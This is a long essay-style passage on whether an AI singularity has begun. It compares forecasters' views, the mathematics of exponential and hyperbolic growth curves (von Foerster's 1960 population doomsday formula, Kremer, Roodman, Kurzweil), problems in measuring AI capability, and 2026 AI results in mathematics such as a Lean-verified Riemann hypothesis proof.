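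Altman's essay has a more general answer to people who see only ordinary life around them. He wrote that wonders become routine and that living through the singularity will probably feel manageable, so ordinary life is no evidence against it. Bostrom made a related point with the black hole analogy, in which someone who falls past the event horizon notices nothing special at the time. Sceptics should grant this, but if being in the singularity feels the same as not being in it, Altman's impression of being in it is no evidence that it has begun.

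Naam's criticism applies more to the original *AI 2027* scenario than to the November forecast. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had listed the weaknesses of using the time horizon for prediction, including that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough. By then they had begun to use other measures, such as how much AI speeds up a company's programmers and how much revenue it brings in. Estimates of the speed-up, however, rely on staff's reports about themselves, which Lifland and colleagues admit may be too optimistic.

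In August the podcaster Robert Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence of acceleration and found it impressive but less decisive than it first appears. For him, one of the biggest open questions is why models do so much better at clean tasks than at messy ones. In the best attempts to measure this gap, researchers have put AI in charge of simulated vending machines and of a real café and shop, where it has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. People who expect more training to close the gap will side with the forecasters, while those who think messy work needs a kind of learning that models lack will side with Bostrom or Marcus, at least about the timing.

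### What they disagree about

Much of the disagreement over whether the singularity has begun is about what the word means. Altman sees a larval version of recursive self-improvement, Bostrom sees its first stirrings, and Hassabis sees a dress rehearsal. These descriptions are nearly the same, but Altman concludes that we are in the singularity, Bostrom that we have yet to see more than its beginnings, and Hassabis that we are in the foothills. If asked whether AI can carry out AI research without human involvement, they would probably all say no, as would Marcus and Russell. Huang's claim that we have reached AGI but not the singularity also makes sense once both terms are defined.

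Some of the disagreement is about present facts, and better evidence could settle it. METR's estimate for Anthropic and the figure OpenAI gives for itself can't both be typical of the leading companies, although each could be right for the company it describes. Naam and the forecasters disagree about how well test results carry over to real work. Barrat thinks control has already slipped, while Marcus thinks people could switch everything off tomorrow. These disagreements would remain even if everyone defined "singularity" the same way, and they are hard to settle partly because companies hold most of the data.

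The widest disagreement is about what comes next, and it doesn't divide people the same way as the question of whether the singularity has begun. Russell, who denies that it has begun, is far more alarmed than Altman, who says it has and looks forward to it. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who put the intelligence explosion in 2027, want the companies to pause. They and Marcus could agree on every measurement made so far and still differ by years in their forecasts, because they disagree about whether AI's help with AI research will keep compounding or meet an obstacle that slows it.

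Marcus doesn't expect superintelligence this decade, while the AI Futures Project gives it a good chance of arriving before 2028. Zvi falls between them and would be surprised but not shocked to reach the end of 2028 without something close to a superhuman AI researcher. All three forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If governments or companies do slow it, as Lifland and his colleagues hope, we could still not know who was right when 2028 ends.

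## Growth curves that reach infinity and curves that only get steeper

Altman's "one smooth curve" and Amodei's "AI exponential" are claims about the shape of a graph. Some curves climb very fast but stay finite at every date, while others rise slowly for centuries and then reach infinity on a particular date. The growth-curve criterion requires the second kind, and people have been looking for one since 1960.

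### Steady doublings and shrinking doublings

In exponential growth, the increase is proportional to what is already there. CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on a Princeton University blog, gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year. If N is the balance and a is the interest rate, then

dN/dt = aN,

where dN/dt is the speed at which N grows. The solution is N = N₀e^(at), where N₀ is the opening balance. At 1% the account doubles about every 70 years, whether it holds a hundred pounds or a hundred million, and it never becomes infinite.

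Now suppose the bank raises the interest rate in step with the balance, so that an account twice as big earns twice the percentage. The rate is then aN instead of a, and

dN/dt = aN².

The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/N. Its speed of change is −(dN/dt)/N², which comes to −a. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year, in a straight line, and it has to hit zero on some date t₀. At that moment N is infinite. In symbols, 1/N = a(t₀ − t), or

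N = C/(t₀ − t), with C = 1/a.

This is hyperbolic growth. The growth rate is 1/(t₀ − t), which is 1% a year when a century remains before t₀ and 10% a year when ten years remain. N doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Scott Alexander's blog post *1960* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary world that has 100 million people in AD 1 and takes a thousand years to double its population for the first time. The table compares his dates with those for exponential growth.

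| People | Year, if each doubling takes half as long as the last | Year, if every doubling takes 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 | 1 |
| 200 million | 1000 | 1000 |
| 400 million | 1500 | 2000 |
| 800 million | 1750 | 3000 |
| 1.6 billion | 1875 | 4000 |

In the middle column, infinitely many doublings fit before the year 2000, because 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … adds up to 2,000. The two worlds have the same population in AD 1000, so somebody living then who knew only the two totals could not have told which world they were in.

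### Friday 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued that the human population had grown along a hyperbolic curve for two thousand years. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a bottle. *Doomsday* argued that this need not hold for creatures that can talk to one another. People form coalitions and face nature almost as a single group, so a larger population may grow faster.

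They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve in which the growth rate rises with population. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the plain hyperbola. The formula missed the estimates by about 7% on average and reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. With that margin no single day means anything. Von Foerster picked a Friday the 13th that was also his own birthday, as Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026) recalls. The paper reassured readers that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve: "They will be squeezed to death."

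An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so it gives no doomsday date. The paper's best evidence for a curve that does is how stable the predicted date was. By the paper's calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30.

The table compares the formula with what happened. The counts up to 1990 are those in Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

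| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |

For thirty years the formula underestimated the population. In the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many professional projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and the actual population fell below its predictions only around 1993. Its error then grew quickly, and by 2020 it predicted more than three times the actual population.

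The date, 13 November 2026, has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. A research institute in Vienna, von Foerster's birthplace, held a "Doomsday Conference" on the limits of forecasting.

### Why population left the curve

Michael Kremer, an economist who later won a Nobel prize, worked out why population might follow a hyperbola in the first place. His simple model has three assumptions:

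- Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and once somebody has invented it, everybody can use it. So the level of technology, A, grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people: the rate is gN, where g is inventiveness per person.
- People work a fixed amount of land, so extra hands add less and less. Output is A × N^α, with α below 1, and income per person is A × N^(α−1).
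- When income rises above subsistence the population grows, and when it falls below, the population shrinks. Income therefore keeps returning to the same level.

If income per person is constant, A × N^(α−1) must be constant too, so population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If 1 − α is a third, which Kremer calls a generous estimate, population grows three times as fast. Since technology grows at the rate gN, population grows at the rate gN/(1 − α), which is the hyperbolic equation with a = g/(1 − α).

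The model predicts that, among societies isolated from one another, those that started with more people would have advanced faster, and Kremer found that they did.

The third assumption stopped holding. People can only reproduce so fast, so once technology improved quickly enough, incomes began to rise. In Kremer's fuller model, people with high incomes then choose to have fewer children. In his figures, world population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s and 1.8% in the 1980s. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Forscher berechneten 1960 den Weltuntergang* (2026). Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a cut of almost exactly that size and proposed a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population, to achieve it.

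The demographer Dalkhat Ediev gives another reason in Heute's *Physiker sagte Weltuntergang für 13. November voraus* (2026). Population growth had sped up mainly because fewer children were dying, and child mortality cannot fall below zero. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* reports that the economist Javier Birchenall thinks the mathematics was sound and the mistake was treating temporary demographic changes as timeless laws. To make fun of the method, Birchenall extended Japan's present population decline to the whole world and found that the last person would vanish on 5 May 3108.

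Slate Star Codex dates the break to 1960, the year the paper came out, while the newspapers put it around 1993. By the formula, 1960 is too early, because the curve was rising about 1.5% a year then and the actual population was growing 2%. The curve's growth rate passed the real one in the mid-1970s, but by then the population was well above the curve, which took almost twenty more years to catch up. Someone who watched only the total population would have noticed the break two decades late, so it is better to watch the growth rate.

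Alexander's larger argument is about the world economy. Its doubling time had been shrinking for millennia but stopped shrinking around 1960, and he thinks the cause is the same. More output used to mean more food, more people and so more inventors, but in the industrial age it increasingly meant more machines, and "tractors can't invent things". In his view, the economy was therefore no longer heading for a singularity.

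AI could restore the missing link, because money could then buy researchers directly. In the comments under his post, Alexander adds that hyperbolic growth returns only if extra money keeps buying extra research speed. An AI that doubles a scientist's speed is not enough, since giving the scientist two such AIs won't triple it. Tom Davidson, who studied the economic models for the funder Open Philanthropy, reaches a similar conclusion in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. The models he finds most plausible assume diminishing returns to research, and in those models growth can keep accelerating if more output leads to more people. So he is not surprised that growth hasn't sped up since 1880.

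In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko repeats the population fit with modern data. He plots 1/N, where N is the population, because it should fall in a straight line if growth is hyperbolic. The plot is very nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000, and the line reaches zero in 2030 when extended. But the fit works only from 1700. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, and so slow that the population took about three thousand years to triple. Growth then accelerated gently until about 1693, when its speed quadrupled. Yakovenko attributes this change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, the two thousand years that von Foerster described with a single curve contained two different ones.

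After 2000 the points rise above the line. Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a hump-shaped curve, which predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then decline. The curve fits three centuries of data well, as the hyperbola did, but its forecast already looks wrong because the November estimate of 8.3 billion is above the predicted peak. Yakovenko used World Bank counts, which run slightly lower, but the difference is too small to change that conclusion. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

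### World output and the year 2047

David Roodman, then also at Open Philanthropy, asked whether economic output had done what population failed to do. He used estimates of the world's total production from 10,000 BCE, when it was worth about $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was worth $74 trillion. His technical paper, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from a general equation that covers both kinds of growth:

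dy/dt = s × y^(1+B).

Here y is output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, output follows the hyperbola above. Any B greater than 0 makes output reach infinity on a finite date. Roodman added random shocks to represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a non-technical account, uses a small example to show where the acceleration comes from. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to add one unit of each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each stock grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6. Tripling every stock multiplies output by nine (3 ×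 3), to 36, compared with a fourfold increase in the previous generation.

Standard growth models avoid this because economists assume that technology advances at a pace set outside the model, however much a society spends on research. Roodman concludes that these models produce steady growth mainly because their designers assumed it.

Starting from output in 2019, Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047 for the explosion, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. It puts the chance of no explosion ever at 1 in 10⁶⁹. These numbers allow for historical accidents and for error in the estimates, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong, and there are signs that it is. When Roodman starts the same model in 10,000 BCE, the median explosion comes in 1527. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in more than 90% of the paths he simulated from earlier data, so the industrial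 take-off was sharper than his smooth acceleration allows. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. His simplest curve puts output at $500 trillion in 2037, which would take growth of about 11% a year from 2019, compared with an average of less than 4% from 2000 to 2019.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. Like Johansen and Sornette, he takes the infinity as a sign that something the model leaves out will start to matter. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a new explosion. But when he added to the model natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the explosion turned into a crash. He concludes from the 2047 date that the system is unstable and could shoot up or collapse.

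Critics doubt that history shows one long acceleration. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* questions the hyperbolic fit, and the debate beneath it was partly about whether a few separate jumps, such as farming and industry, describe the past better. A reply there, evidently from Roodman, says that B need not be exactly 1, because any value above zero still makes the curve reach infinity. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether history moved in jumps, and Yakovenko's sudden change around 1693 favours the view that it did. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the accelerating pattern a reasonable but ambiguous fit, which seems fair given how rough the ancient figures are. If history did move in jumps, another is still possible, but we couldn't use a growth curve to predict when it would happen.

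### Kurzweil's exponential

Ray Kurzweil relies on another kind of curve. In his "law of accelerating returns", he argues that the products of each stage of evolution, first in living things and then in technology, are used to make the next, so each stage comes sooner. Engineers, for example, design new chips on computers that run on the old ones. Any single technology eventually reaches its limits, but by then another has taken over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Overall measures, such as how much computing a dollar buys, therefore keep growing exponentially. Kurzweil adds that the growth rate itself slowly rises, because a successful technology attracts more money and more people.

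Even a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, stays finite at every date, as Roodman notes of an older population model. Slate Star Codex is therefore unfair to Kurzweil when it suggests that he expected the economy to become literally infinite. He claims that change will be so fast that it looks infinite to people who have not enhanced their minds.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity depends on a threshold he chose. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005, which he thought would be enough to transform human life. If capacity doubles every year, a threshold of a million times would make the date ten years earlier.

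Kurzweil's other date, 2029, is for AI that matches people, and he has given it since 1999. His test is a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and try to tell which is which. He kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and has held to them since. His main defence is an updated version of his old chart. In a talk that year he said that the computing a dollar buys had increased 75 quadrillion times since 1939. He has changed the threshold for 2045, which he now describes as the time when people will have multiplied their intelligence a million times by connecting their brains to computers.

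Kurzweil can also point out that other people's forecasts have moved closer to his. In 1999 many experts thought human-level AI was a century away. Now Legg's forecast for minimal AGI is earlier than 2029, and Musk and Altman have declared the singularity almost two decades before Kurzweil's date of 2045. This is an impressive record for his 2029 forecast of human-level AI, but it gives much less support to his 2045 forecast, which depends on the same trend continuing for another sixteen years.

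Kurzweil's best-known charts plot milestones from the origin of life through language and farming to the computer. The gaps between milestones shrink towards the present, following a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. Critics accused him of choosing events to suit his argument, so he combined fifteen lists that other people had drawn up. His sources included Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who became one of his sharpest critics.

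Modis argues that Kurzweil mistakes the first half of an S-curve for an exponential. The two look nearly the same until growth starts to slow, as growth in nature always does. He also objects to talk of a "knee" where an exponential takes off, because an exponential has no such point. In 2021 he looked for the milestones that exponential growth should have produced in the previous twenty years, about five as important as the internet, nuclear energy or the discovery of DNA's structure, and could find none.

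The AI developed since then probably belongs on the list, as Kurzweil's supporters could argue, but it would add only one milestone when several were due on his schedule. The list also depends on its compilers' judgment. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so a list made in 1900 would probably have had railways, telegraphs and telephones clustered near 1900. Combining fifteen lists does not remove a bias that all fifteen compilers share. Counts of people or dollars don't have this problem, so von Foerster's failed curve is better evidence than Kurzweil's milestones.

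### Equally steep from everywhere

Modis's point about the knee leads to a general objection to exponential curves: the view Altman described, vertical ahead and flat behind, is the same at every date, so the singularity always seems about to happen. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made this objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), and the neuroscientist Anil Seth has raised it against the present excitement about AI.

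Apart from its scale, an exponential curve looks the same from any starting time. After s years, N₀e^(at) becomes N₀e^(a(t+s)), which equals (N₀e^(as)) × e^(at). This is the same curve with a larger starting number, so rescaling the vertical axis makes the new graph lie exactly on top of the old one. In physicists' terms, Yakovenko writes, exponential growth is symmetric under shifts in time.

A commenter in an online discussion of Kelly's essay replied that Kelly was attacking a straw man, because mathematical models of the singularity use faster-than-exponential growth. The reply is correct about those models. On a hyperbola, observers can calculate the time left from the growth rate. If a quantity is growing at 2% a year, it will reach infinity in 50 years, and if it is growing at 10%, it will do so in 10 years. But the reply works only for people who can show that their percentage growth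 rate is rising. Kurzweil's charts and Altman's essay don't depend on an infinity, so Kelly's objection applies fully to them.

A date can also be special for reasons outside the curve. When an epidemic doubles every week, the week the hospitals run out of beds matters a great deal, even though the growth rate is the same as in every other week. Kendiukhov's weak singularity, in which machines overtake people even if progress is steady, would be special in this way. Anyone who uses this to argue that the singularity has begun has to name the threshold and show that AI has crossed it, and the steepness of the curve adds nothing to that argument.

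Speed relative to a human life matters too. Ten thousand years ago, population grew so slowly that nobody noticed the change in a lifetime. If something important doubles every few months, laws and careers may never catch up, even if the doubling time stays constant. That would be a serious problem, and people could reasonably call it a new era. But the era would have begun when the doubling time first became too short, and the steepness of the graph today doesn't show when that happened.

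### What the vertical axis measures

So far N has been something people can count, but AI ability is harder to measure. Gregory Lewis, who was working for the research group Forethought, argues in *General capability* (2026) that nobody has a scale on which one extra unit always means the same improvement, and he thinks most talk of exponential AI progress fails for this reason. Percentage growth also requires a scale with a true zero. Two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one degree, because zero Celsius is only the point where water freezes. Similarly, someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it makes no sense to call them 50% better.

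Lewis compares two popular graphs. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the scores of many AI tests into one number, has risen more or less in a straight line, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. He argues that they are basically the same picture with the vertical axis stretched. In METR's set of tasks, a model's horizon roughly doubles with every additional 6% of tasks it solves, so steady gains in score appear as exponential gains in hours. He thinks this happens because the time a person needs multiplies as tasks get harder.

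Treating hours as a direct measure of ability gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. On that scale, one routine update would have added more ability than the whole previous history of AI. The index is no safer, because its designers have to assume a curve that converts test scores into ability, and that curve determines how large each step looks. Both measures seemed to show progress speeding up in 2024. Lewis suspects this was partly because testers introduced many reasoning tests just as companies released models built for reasoning, but he admits that his evidence is far from conclusive.

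The AI researcher François Chollet made an earlier form of the complaint in *The Singularity is not coming*. Spending on science and the speed of computers have grown exponentially, he wrote, but nobody understood physics fifty times better in 1990 than in 1940. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from February 2026, shows by accident how much the choice of axis matters. Its writer fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI and found that only the number of papers on "emergent" AI behaviour curved towards infinity, which it would reach in 2034. He joked that people were speeding up while the machines improved at a constant rate. But one of his other measures was a test score that cannot go above 100%, and another was the logarithm of the amount of AI text a dollar buys, so a straight line there means exponential growth.

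One objection Lewis considers to his own argument is that hours are a natural unit because employers pay for labour by the hour, so an AI that can do tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. He grants this some force, but while horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of programmers found effects ranging from 20% slower work with AI to 20% faster. If hours on a test measured usefulness directly, the programmers should have gained far more.

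Another reply is that early thermometers had the same problem. Mercury and alcohol expand a little differently, and no one knew which gave the true temperature. Physicists eventually found a real scale by going back and forth between theory and measurement. Lewis hopes that this will happen with AI but doesn't expect it soon. Different measures of AI give curves with different basic shapes, which is a larger discrepancy than the one between mercury and alcohol.

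Curves that reach infinity withstand his objection better than exponentials do. The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, with no sudden upturn, while the logarithm of a hyperbola has a different shape from the original but still goes to infinity on the same date. This difference is less useful in practice because real data always stop before infinity, and one can straighten any rising curve over the range of the data by choosing the right scale.

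The best reply is to measure something that has a unit. Lewis himself thinks money is the least bad choice, because a doubling of output or unemployment means something without any theory of intelligence. The time a laboratory needs for a given piece of research would also work. Some claims don't need a unit. To say that a machine beats the best mathematicians, we only need to know how they rank, and stretching the axis doesn't change the ranking.

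## Whether machines outdo people at every intellectual task

Ranking machines against people is enough to test for superhuman ability as Good and Vinge meant it, but the rankings have to cover every intellectual activity. Taken literally, this standard requires a machine to beat the best mathematician at mathematics, the best historian at history and the best comedian at writing jokes. The machine fails if even one person is still better in one field, which is presumably why definitions of superintelligence tend to say "practically every" field.

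People who announce superintelligence often have evidence for a different claim:

- Machines are better than everybody in some fields. Pocket calculators achieved this at arithmetic half a century ago.
- Machines are better than most people in most fields. This is close to Legg's minimal AGI, and a machine could manage it while losing to a specialist everywhere.
- Machines are better than all of humanity working together. This asks for more than Good did, since no single person can do what a whole profession does.

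### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which get rarer as numbers get bigger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only 7.8% of those up to a million, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* In 1859 Bernhard Riemann found a way to estimate how many primes lie below any given number. How far off the estimate can be depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Riemann guessed that all its zeros, apart from some obvious ones, lie on a single line.

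Levent Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks. His letter announcing it, which Zvi quotes at length, comes with a timeline that starts on 6 October, with a related result OpenAI had just announced, and ends on 16 November.

Mathematicians had already proved a related hypothesis, in which objects resembling polynomials replace whole numbers. One of the proofs, by Stepanov, counts how many times over a function vanishes at a point. This requires differentiation, and nobody can differentiate a whole number. Alpöge saw how to combine two different ideas in a toy version of the problem, and he found the real setting that matched it. He and Claude then tried chaining "theta lifts", which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another, so that each link would imitate one of Stepanov's repeated zeros. Claude suggested using √X links for a sum over the primes up to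 X. Alpöge writes that there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he also admits he has not mastered some of the mathematics in the proof.

He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than as a paper. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another. A day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematical library, certified the proof. Two of the checkers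 they used have been proved unable to accept a wrong argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that someone also rebuilt the whole project on an isolated machine and got the same 61.5 billion bytes.

A checker can still approve a valid proof of the wrong statement. James Maynard, a Fields Medallist at Oxford, raised this possibility on the first day. The Lean and Mathlib groups therefore certified the statement as well as the proof, so the hypothesis is true. In November it was much less clear why it is true, and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that no human yet understood the proof. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines, and VentureBeat reports that readable explanations are starting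 to appear.

The proof shows a machine and an expert together outdoing everyone who had tried before, but it is less clear that the machine itself outdid the best people. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. An unaided person may also have come close. Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had spent almost twelve years on a different proof without using AI, and his unfinished draft of more than 900 pages came out the same day. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, found it credible and without major gaps, though Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says that substantive gaps remained. If the draft holds up, people could prove the result without AI, but Masullo took about a hundred times as long.

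### Four thousand open problems

OpenAI's results of 6 October are better evidence of what AI can do without a person guiding it. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. For most of them, it used a single prompt telling the model to solve the problem even if nobody had done so before. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model used about three hours' worth of computing for each solution it found.

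It produced results on 372 of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63% of these fully solved and says it solved special cases of another 27%, and that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, three proofs had been removed and fourteen others had needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer call normal for frontier mathematics.

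One of the results nearly anticipated Alpöge's. Mathematicians already knew of a region to the right of Riemann's line where the zeta function has no zeros, but that region got thinner higher up. OpenAI's model found a strip with no zeros at any height. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich said that a person who proved this would get a Fields Medal at once. The result was one of the few that took more than one prompt.

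The model made no progress on roughly nine out of ten of the 4,000 problems, and OpenAI hasn't said which ones, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out. Knowing which ones would help, but the failures don't show that people are still ahead, since people hadn't solved any of these problems either. An AI's score on open problems can show only where it is ahead of people. To find out where people are still better, you would have to test the AI on theorems that people have proved, in versions whose proofs it has never read.

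*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the broadest count, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The record for a single year in that period was four, so the new annual rate is about sixteen times the old record.

The jump in the count probably exaggerates the jump in ability. In August, OpenAI announced ten earlier results from a model called Astra, including a proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, which had been a central open question in the study of symmetry. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two older models also proved it, in ordinary chats, once people knew the problem was within reach. Those models already had the ability, but nobody had asked them properly.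 Some of the 32 problems may have been solved in the same half-year because companies began trying famous problems by the thousand.

### What kind of mathematics it is

AI doesn't rely on counterexamples more than people do, although The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, asked in August why AI tends to find them instead of proofs. A counterexample can be easier to find, because one object that breaks a rule refutes it. But only 21% of the October results were counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems in djbinder's ranking, they made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

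A better question is whether AI has had any new ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In The Algorithmic Bridge's view, Claude invented no new type of mathematics. But it did help make a new connection, which mathematicians have always counted as creative work. Similarly, in October Roman Sauer found his favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). The trick was his own, but he hadn't thought of using it on those problems.

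Good's criterion covers every intellectual activity, and for mathematicians that includes deciding which questions are worth asking. Riemann couldn't prove his hypothesis, but he came up with a question that kept people busy for 167 years, and The Algorithmic Bridge doubts that today's AI could do the same. There is one small sign that it might learn to, though it falls far short of asking a question like Riemann's. In August, Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but noticed that its attempt had produced a different new result about the zeta function. Anthropic says that Claude volunteered to write this up and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

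Mathematicians' work also includes explaining why results are true. *Slopocalypse*, a blog post about the October release, argues that the profession rewards solving problems only as a stand-in for its real goal, new understanding. Many mathematicians felt the same way about Alpöge's proof. Maksym Radziwiłł, of New York University, said that scientists ask "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer that at all.

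### Where AI still falls short

The clearest recent measure is ARC-AGI, which tests whether an AI can teach itself a new skill from visual puzzles unlike anything in its training. On 24 July 2026 the best model scored 30.2%, while people generally score close to 100%, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. In July, ordinary people were still far ahead of the best AI at something most of them find easy. The gap may be smaller now, since OpenAI and Anthropic have since produced their big autumn results.

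The score fits Bostrom's complaint that models can't keep learning on the job. Because its weights are fixed, a model has to keep what it learns in outside notes or files. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), which reprints Riemer and Peter's article, adds that an AI agent's goal is also kept outside the model, and software has to feed it back at every step. If the files are good enough, this is less of a handicap than it sounds. The work on the Riemann hypothesis went on for six weeks, with each step building on the ones before. The handicap matters more in jobs where useful knowledge isn't written down, such as which supplier always delivers late.

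Anil Seth told Live Science that AI is very good at coding and mathematical proofs but much weaker at commonsense reasoning and doing things in the real world. Physical skill mostly falls outside Good's criterion, which is about intellectual activity, so a machine could meet it without being able to fold a shirt. Common sense clearly falls within it, and so does ordinary office work, where Naam found that models manage much shorter tasks than their test results suggest.

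### Hard problems or checkable ones

Alexandr Wang thinks AI has done so much better at mathematics than in other fields because of practical obstacles in those fields. As a precedent, he points to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to excel at the AIME, an American mathematics contest for teenagers. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* reports his view that the hardest AIME problems take more intellect than everyday engineering, coding or business. The models still couldn't do those jobs, because they lacked context and know-how. Over the next two years, researchers supplied much of what was missing, and AI became good at coding and cybersecurity.

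Wang expects the same to happen on a larger scale after the Riemann proof. He writes that the remaining gaps "are no longer intelligence; they are domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*).

The opposing explanation is that AI gets good at tasks whose results a computer can check. Companies train models partly on huge numbers of problems with checkable answers, reinforcing whatever led to the right ones. Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about AI than Wang, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Defector arranges the sciences on a scale from deductive fields, where logic settles everything, to inductive ones, which require experiments. AI overtook people first in pure mathematics, then in theoretical computer science, which is just as deductive.

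Wang's precedent fits this explanation equally well. In coding and hacking, the fields where AI improved most after 2024, a computer can also tell whether an attempt has worked, by checking whether the program passes its tests or the intruder gets in.

AI probably doesn't need a checker while it works. For the ten results in August, OpenAI's model first found the arguments, then people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and only afterwards did it translate them into Lean. Most of the October results had no complete Lean certificate. It is more plausible that AI needs a checker during training, because a model that has practised on millions of checkable problems may be able to apply the skill to similar problems that nobody has checked yet.

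Two results in physics show how far that skill extends. In November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page quantum theory of gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. The work used about 400 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), at least twenty times as many as Leech and colleagues estimate for a typical October solution. Physicists are still debating the theory. Nathaniel Craig, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, used Astra to work on an old obstacle to putting the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, on a grid of points so that computers can simulate it. Craig supplied a strategy, and Astra led the detailed proof, part of it in Lean. He calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

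Both explanations predict this. No computer can mark a theory of gravity, but experimentation is also on Wang's list of what is missing.

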